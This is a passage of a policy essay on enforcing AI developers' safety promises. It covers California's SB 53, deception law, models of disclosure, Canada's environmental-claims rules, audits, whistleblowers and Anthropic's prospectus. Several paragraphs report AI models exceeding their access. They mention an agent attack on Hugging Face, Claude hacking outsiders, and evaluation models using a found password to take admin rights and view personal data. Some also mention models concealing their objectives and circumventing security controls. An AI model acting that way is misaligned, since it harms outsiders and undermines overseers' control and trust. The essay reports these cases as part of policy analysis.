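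Florida doesn't include the pledge in its list of deceptive statements. The list consists mainly of claims about the current product, such as that ChatGPT is safe to use and has gone through adequate safety testing. Lawyers will probably keep choosing claims like these because they are easier to win with, which would leave many promises about future safeguards unenforced.

Deception law is also aimed at consumers, so, like contract law, it does little for outsiders whom stolen model weights would endanger. Public nuisance law gives them some protection because it doesn't require anyone to have relied on a promise. Bonta's office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

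Penalties for deceptive conduct can be larger than SB 53's. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. If a court treated 1,000 misled subscribers as 1,000 violations, the maximum would be $10 million, ten times SB 53's limit for one breach of a framework.

A company can avoid most of this by openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. People who relied on the promise may be angry, but nobody who reads the company's website afterwards will be misled. The company can also avoid making a firm promise in the first place by writing "we aim to".

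### Whether binding promises become modest promises

The main objection to making a company's own rules binding is that it puts companies with demanding rules at a disadvantage, because a company with an empty framework can't break the law. Under any of these laws, a careful lawyer will therefore advise a developer to promise less.

The size of the penalty affects how serious this problem is. Suppose an ambitious security promise would bring a company $2 million in goodwill, but the company has a 30% chance of failing to keep it for reasons beyond its control. Even if every failure is punished, California's $1 million cap limits the expected fine to $300,000, so the company still gains by promising. With a $10 million cap, the expected fine could reach $3 million, and the company would choose weaker wording.

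Lawsuits may do more than SB 53's fines to encourage developers to word their commitments modestly. Florida cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to argue that the company rushed its testing of GPT-4o, and the state would have had less to quote if OpenAI had not published the framework.

It isn't yet clear whether the laws have had this effect. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the promise was in its voluntary policy and the company had other reasons for dropping it. On one risk, loss of control, the law seems to have led OpenAI to promise more than it had volunteered. The EU's code is probably why OpenAI's legal framework covers this risk when its older voluntary framework doesn't. However, OpenAI then allegedly didn't do what it had written.

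That example supports one reply to the objection, which is that a law can require minimum content. Under SB 53's ten topics, a company can't leave out security or internal use, but it can still say very little about them. The EU's code is more useful here because it names specific risks and asks signatories to define tiers for them. A legislature could add requirements that are easy to check, such as a date for every safeguard and a statement of what the company will do if the safeguard isn't ready.

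The public can also compare companies' frameworks, which could make a company with a weak one look worse than its competitors. But outsiders could already do this before SB 53 took effect, and most companies still hadn't matched their competitors' best promises. Similarly, hardly anyone noticed when firms missed their climate targets. SB 53 makes comparison easier by requiring large developers to cover the same topics, but it also lets them redact trade secrets and security details, which hides some of what a reader would most want to compare. Comparison probably helps most when a large customer or insurer uses it to decide whom to deal with.

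The strongest reply is for the state to set minimum requirements for the most important safeguards instead of relying on the company's word. California considered a version of this in SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

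A legal floor can be too vague or too precise. "Unreasonable risk" is about as vague as anything in a company's framework, and Hochul's objection to the first version of the RAISE Act shows that governments also struggle to be specific. A precise standard can be impossible to meet, like the highest level of security for model weights, or out of date within a year. The floor should therefore consist of things that developers can already do and inspectors can check. Plausible candidates are outside testing before release, continuous monitoring of experimental models and a shutdown mechanism that the company regularly tests.

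Beyond its minimum requirements, a law could treat goals differently from rules. A company that missed a goal would have to report this honestly, and it would be fined for lying about its progress but not for missing the goal. Companies would then have much less reason to word their commitments modestly. SB 53 already bans misleading statements, which is part of what such a law would need. But companies would also have an incentive to call every commitment a goal, so the minimum requirements would need to cover the most important safeguards.

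On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, and became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger protection against models that circumvent internal security controls.

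The request addresses a gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. An agent that took over another company's computers without endangering confidential information might not meet this definition.

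OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for a legal requirement. After July it needed to monitor its experimental models closely whether or not the law changed, and regulators were likely to demand it. A law requiring the same monitoring of every frontier developer would make OpenAI's competitors pay for it too, which a voluntary promise by OpenAI could not do.

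## What disclosure requirements do to promises and to compliance

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack although SB 53 did not require it to. Lawmakers can't rely on every developer to disclose bad news voluntarily, so they write disclosure requirements, which can cover a firm's plan, its results against that plan, and its failures. SB 53 requires some of each: a framework, summaries of risk assessments, and reports of the most serious incidents.

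| What the firm discloses | How this can raise compliance | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan | Outsiders know what to check and can compare rivals' plans, and staff can cite the plan in a budget dispute | The firm writes a vaguer plan |
| Its results | Readers see a shortfall without an investigation, and managers know in advance that they will have to report it | The firm picks an easy measure or avoids a test it might fail |
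| Its failures | Regulators can look for the same failure at other firms, and rivals can avoid it | The firm hides failures or stops looking for them, because an admission invites lawsuits |

A firm's results are hard to judge unless it published a target first and has to report on that same target later. Without that reporting requirement, it can quietly drop the target, as many firms did with their climate goals for 2020. Anthropic organises its page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments by area of focus, because the commitments overlap. That makes the page easier to read, but a breach would be much easier to spot in a list that marked each promise as kept, late or missed.

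### Why silence can be bad news

In theory, customers can infer that a developer's model is unsafe from its silence, even if no law requires disclosure. Suppose every developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, the scores are evenly spread, and any developer can prove its score for free. If nobody publishes, customers assume an average of 50, so developers above 50 publish. Customers then assume that the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until all but the lowest-scoring developers gain by publishing, and customers assume that any silent developer has a score near 0.

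The argument fails if a silent firm might not know its score. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, build this possibility into a model of firms and investors. If a quarter of firms don't know their scores, the process stops at a score of about 33. Half of the silent firms then don't know their scores, which average 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Investors value all of them at 33, so a firm with a score of 20 does better by staying silent.

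AI developers can often say truthfully that they don't know how safe a model is. Anthropic warned in its 2026 share-offering prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", partly because models have become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). As measurement gets worse, readers learn less from a developer's silence, because the developer may not know how safe its model is.

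Franke and Simons also assume that firms that publish tell the truth. If a developer with a score of 20 can claim 90 without much risk, a claim of 90 is not evidence of a high score. Customers then discount every report, so an honest developer gains little by publishing its own.

A disclosure law can force out some of the bad news. In the model, firms with scores below a threshold must publish them, and the regulator is likeliest to catch those with the worst scores. A firm that it catches loses the extra value it gained from silence and pays a penalty of ρ times that amount. Hiding stops being worthwhile when

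φ(1 + ρ) ≥ 1,

where φ is the chance that the regulator catches the firm. If the penalty equals the gain, that chance must be at least 50%.

Suppose the threshold is 30, and the chance of detection falls steadily from 60% at a score of 0 to zero at 30. If the penalty equals the gain, only firms scoring below 5 comply. Raising the penalty by half extends compliance to firms below 10, but raising the chance of detection by half extends it to firms below 13. Increasing detection works better because it makes a firm more likely both to lose its gain and to pay the penalty.

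Franke and Simons conclude that stronger enforcement can also leave less information public overall, although investors' average pricing error falls. As enforcement removes bad firms from the group that stays silent, investors think better of the firms that remain in it, so some fairly good firms no longer bother to publish.

A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 5, and the result, once known, is equally likely to raise or lower the developer's value by 20. If the developer can hide a bad result and nobody knows that it ran the test, it gains 5 on average by testing. If it must publish either result, the possible gain and loss cancel out on average, and it loses the 5 it spent on the test. A law that requires developers to publish their test results therefore has to require the tests as well.

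How much a mandate helps also depends on who pays for accidents. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a firm can pay an independent party to verify that its product is safe, or let customers infer this from the price. If the firm pays little for accidents, a safe product costs it more to supply than an unsafe one. It signals safety with a high price and sells too little. It sometimes does this when verification would be better for everyone, so a mandate may help. If the firm pays for most accidents, a safe product costs it less overall. It then signals safety with a low price, which benefits customers, and disclosure would remove its reason to keep the price low. This favours mandates for AI, where liability is still uncertain, but only for risks to customers, because people outside the market don't see a price or choose a product.

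Daughety and Reinganum also found that a firm has less reason to disclose if some customers assume its product is safe whatever it does. A developer with a strong reputation for safety may therefore feel less pressure to prove it.

### Publishing enough to avoid a law

Firms may publish more when they fear a disclosure law. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) model two firms competing for an investor's money. Each firm decides how accurate its reports will be before it knows what they will show, much as a developer promises risk reports on models it hasn't built.

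The firms prefer vague reports because these can't deter the investor. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of success and pays twice as much as a safe alternative if it succeeds, but nothing if it fails. An unfavorable report will change the investor's mind only if the firm's reports are right more than 60% of the time. A firm can therefore publish less accurate reports and appear open without risking the loss of the investor.

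Under the threat of a law, however, firms in this model mostly disclose just enough that the law would no longer be worth the cost of running it, much as the polluters cut pollution only enough to keep consumers from lobbying.

When a law is cheap to run, the firms may be able to prevent it only if one discloses a lot and the other a little. Each would prefer to disclose little, so they may fail to prevent the law. A regulator may therefore need only the market leaders to sign up. For less risky investments, the firm that discloses more may disclose everything, and investors then do better under the threat of the law than under the law itself.

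The historical record is mixed. American hedge funds became more open but still failed to avert regulation. Companies facing environmental liabilities disclosed more in the early 1990s under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but not enough, and further rules followed in 1996. California's experience with AI looks similar, since developers' inconsistent voluntary reporting was one of the legislature's reasons for SB 53.

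### Canada's rules on environmental claims

Canada tried holding firms liable for what they publish about their environmental plans. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Competition Act so that a business claiming environmental benefits from its activities had to substantiate the claim using an "internationally recognized methodology". The business, rather than the regulator, had the burden of proof. Penalties could reach 3% of worldwide revenue.

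The Pathways Alliance, a group of six large oil sands producers that had advertised a plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, promptly removed almost everything from its website and social media. It blamed uncertainty about how the law would apply. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its goal of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the law and problems with how it had measured progress.

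Caution was rational even for an honest firm. A company with revenue of C$20 billion faced a maximum penalty of C$600 million, so even a 1% risk of the maximum meant an expected cost of C$6 million, a large amount for publishing a web page about its plans. The Act excuses firms from penalties if they can show due diligence, but nobody yet knew how the courts would apply that defence.

Some of the deleted claims may have been misleading, in which case the law worked as intended. The bank's admission about its measurements suggests that the law also made firms check their numbers. But the public lost access to honest plans as well as dishonest ones, and nobody can hold a firm to a plan it has withdrawn. The deletion of a web page also doesn't show whether the firm changed its investments.

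The Competition Bureau, which enforces the law, gave clearer guidance in June 2025, a year after the deletions. For claims about the future, it wanted a concrete, realistic and verifiable plan, interim targets, and meaningful steps already under way. That would be a good standard for AI safety promises too. In its November 2025 budget, the government said it would remove the reference to international methodology and the right of private parties to bring cases over such environmental claims, arguing that the rules had led some firms to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. The general ban on misleading claims was to stay.

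### The American safe harbour for forecasts

The United States, by contrast, limited companies' liability for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Congress created this safe harbour after companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast proved wrong. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company labels the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the company knew the statement was false.

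*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examined 523 companies before and after the Act. In the following year, both the number of companies issuing forecasts and the number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that had faced a higher risk of lawsuits, which suggests that the Act contributed to it. The forecasts did not become noticeably less accurate.

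The safe harbour did not remove all fear of litigation. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, found that even with it in place, companies provided less information after shareholders sued them.

Together with Canada's experience, these studies suggest that liability affects how much firms say about the future. They are weaker evidence that protection from liability would keep developers honest in their AI safety promises. Investors soon learn whether a quarterly profit forecast was right, because the company has to publish audited accounts within months, but nobody publishes an audited measure of whether a developer can stop foreign spies.

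Several American courts treat the safe harbour's two protections as alternatives, so a company that knows its forecast is false may escape a private lawsuit if its warnings are good enough. An AI law's safe harbour for safety promises should instead require both honesty and warnings. It could also lapse if the developer quietly stops reporting on the promise before it is due.

### What each kind of check can find

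*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. Because developers have most of the expertise, they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report says California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

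Much of the law's effect depends on choices California has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials will sort incident reports. Since finishing the paper, one writer has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives incident reports. The last move may help the state, but these job changes show how few people can do this kind of checking without ties to the companies.

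| Source of information | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's risk report | Gaps between its stated reasoning and its plan | Anything it leaves out or doesn't know |
| An incident report | Harm or loss of control that has already happened | Near misses outside the definition, and incidents nobody noticed |
| An outside audit | Skipped tests, weak methods, and differences between reports and practice | Whatever the developer doesn't let the auditor see |
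| A whistleblower | Hidden results, and what managers knew when they made a claim | Problems that staff don't recognise or are afraid to report |

According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on redactions and on choosing outside reviewers. Review can improve such a report even when the reviewer agrees with its conclusion. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. A reader without METR's access could have judged only the reasoning, because they couldn't check the facts behind it.

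Under SB 53, developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. But these periods begin only when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs of the Hugging Face attack for weeks. Companies can also play down incidents. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for telling Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. Regulators should therefore ask for the logs as well as the company's explanation.

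An auditor with access inside the company can find a problem before it causes harm. In September 2026 Altman and Musk supported Amodei's proposal for outside auditors at the leading developers. On 15 October Anthropic said it had given METR "employee-level access" to assess its risks, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such access is much better than reading published reports, but METR depends on the company's permission. An auditor that a company can dismiss has a reason to soften its criticism. SB 53 doesn't require developers to give auditors this access.

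Whistleblowers are the best source on whether a company knew that its report was false. SB 53 protects some of them, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The law's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who sees a falsified test result may have to rely on more general laws.

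Staff may also keep quiet for financial reasons. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so anyone who exposes a serious failure may make themselves and their colleagues poorer.

These checks are more likely to expose a false claim together than alone. If a risk report has a 20% chance of exposing it, an audit 40% and a whistleblower 30%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 66%. That assumes they fail independently. But if the developer never logged what its model did, the report, the audit and the staff may all miss the same thing.

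### What Anthropic told investors

The rules for share prospectuses already allow a company to fail but not to mislead. In the United States, buyers can generally sue a company over a materially false statement in its prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. The 1995 safe harbour for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings, although courts still give weight to specific warnings. A company preparing to sell shares therefore has good reason to list everything that could go wrong.

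The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 had 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that competition could make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security evaluations. One had used a password it found to become an administrator, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks.

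That disclosure is more useful than the general warnings because it describes something that happened. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a past event as only a possibility, so Anthropic had a legal reason to include the disclosure.

The prospectus says less about what Anthropic will do, and offers "no assurance" that the company's safeguards will prove adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. But in a speech when the shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The two statements are compatible, because a company can intend to be careful and still fail. But people who heard only the speech would have expected much more than the prospectus supports.

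Readers also disagree about how candid the document is. Mills calls it unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but wouldn't slow development on its own, but five weeks later the company delayed a model on its own. Legal caution can lead a company to promise investors less than it is prepared to do, even if publicity leads it to promise the public more than that.

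Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also says that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, but NPR reports that the founders can dissolve the trust with a majority of shareholders' votes if all seven founders agree. Investors learn how the company will make safety decisions, but they can't infer from the duty to balance these interests when it would withhold a model.

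Nobody verified the prospectus for the public. Its cover states that the SEC has not passed on its accuracy or adequacy, so its reliability depends largely on the threat of investor lawsuits. Those lawsuits would compensate people who lost money on the shares, not people harmed by a model. Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's $330 billion pension system, had asked Anthropic to postpone the listing until it had dealt adequately with safety and governance, warning that a disaster could lower the share price. Investors like him can press for safety, but mainly where an accident would cost the company money.

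Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors. This would fill a gap, but an auditor would have to check it and someone would need the right to sue if it were false. Otherwise, the company could write it as freely as it writes a voluntary framework.

### Punishing a false report more than an honest failure

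Suppose a developer has missed a safety target. If it admits this, it pays a fine of h and loses a in sales and reputation. If it falsely reports success, there is a chance d that someone exposes it, in which case it loses a and pays a fine of F. Honesty is the cheaper choice when

F ≥ (h + (1 − d)a)/d.

If the admission costs 30 in sales and reputation, the fine for a false report must be at least:

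| Chance of exposing a false report | If an admitted failure carries a fine of 10 | If it carries no fine |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 130 | 90 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 |
| 75% | 23 | 10 |

Excusing honest failures isn't enough to make firms honest, because the bad publicity from admitting a failure still gives them a reason to lie. Better detection helps more. Raising the chance of exposure from 25% to 50% cuts the fine needed to deter lying by more than half, and a smaller fine does less damage when a regulator wrongly accuses an honest firm.

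Excusing every failure that a developer admits would also weaken compliance. If a developer could save 35 by ignoring its target and would lose only 30 by admitting this, it would still gain 5. A fine of 10 for the failure would remove that gain. The regulator should therefore waive the fine only for a developer that reported the problem early and shows that it couldn't have met the target.

SB 53 sets the same $1 million limit for breaking a framework and for making a false statement about compliance. A developer that breaks its framework and lies about it might owe $2 million if exposed, compared with $1 million if it admits the failure. Even without any loss from bad publicity, honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were more than 50%. If the developer would also lose $10 million in business once the failure became known, whether by admission or exposure, that chance would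 have to be more than about 92%. California could fix this by setting the fine for knowingly false reports as a share of revenue and leaving the fine for admitted failures unchanged.

A much larger fine could make reports vaguer, as Canada's did. To prevent that, the law would have to reserve the fine for statements that the developer knew were false or had made no serious attempt to check, and let developers correct mistakes before an investigation begins. It could also require developers to state plainly whether they met each promise, missed it, or can't tell. Developers need the last option because some safeguards are hard to measure, but they would overuse it unless they also had to say what evidence would settle the question and when they expected to have it.
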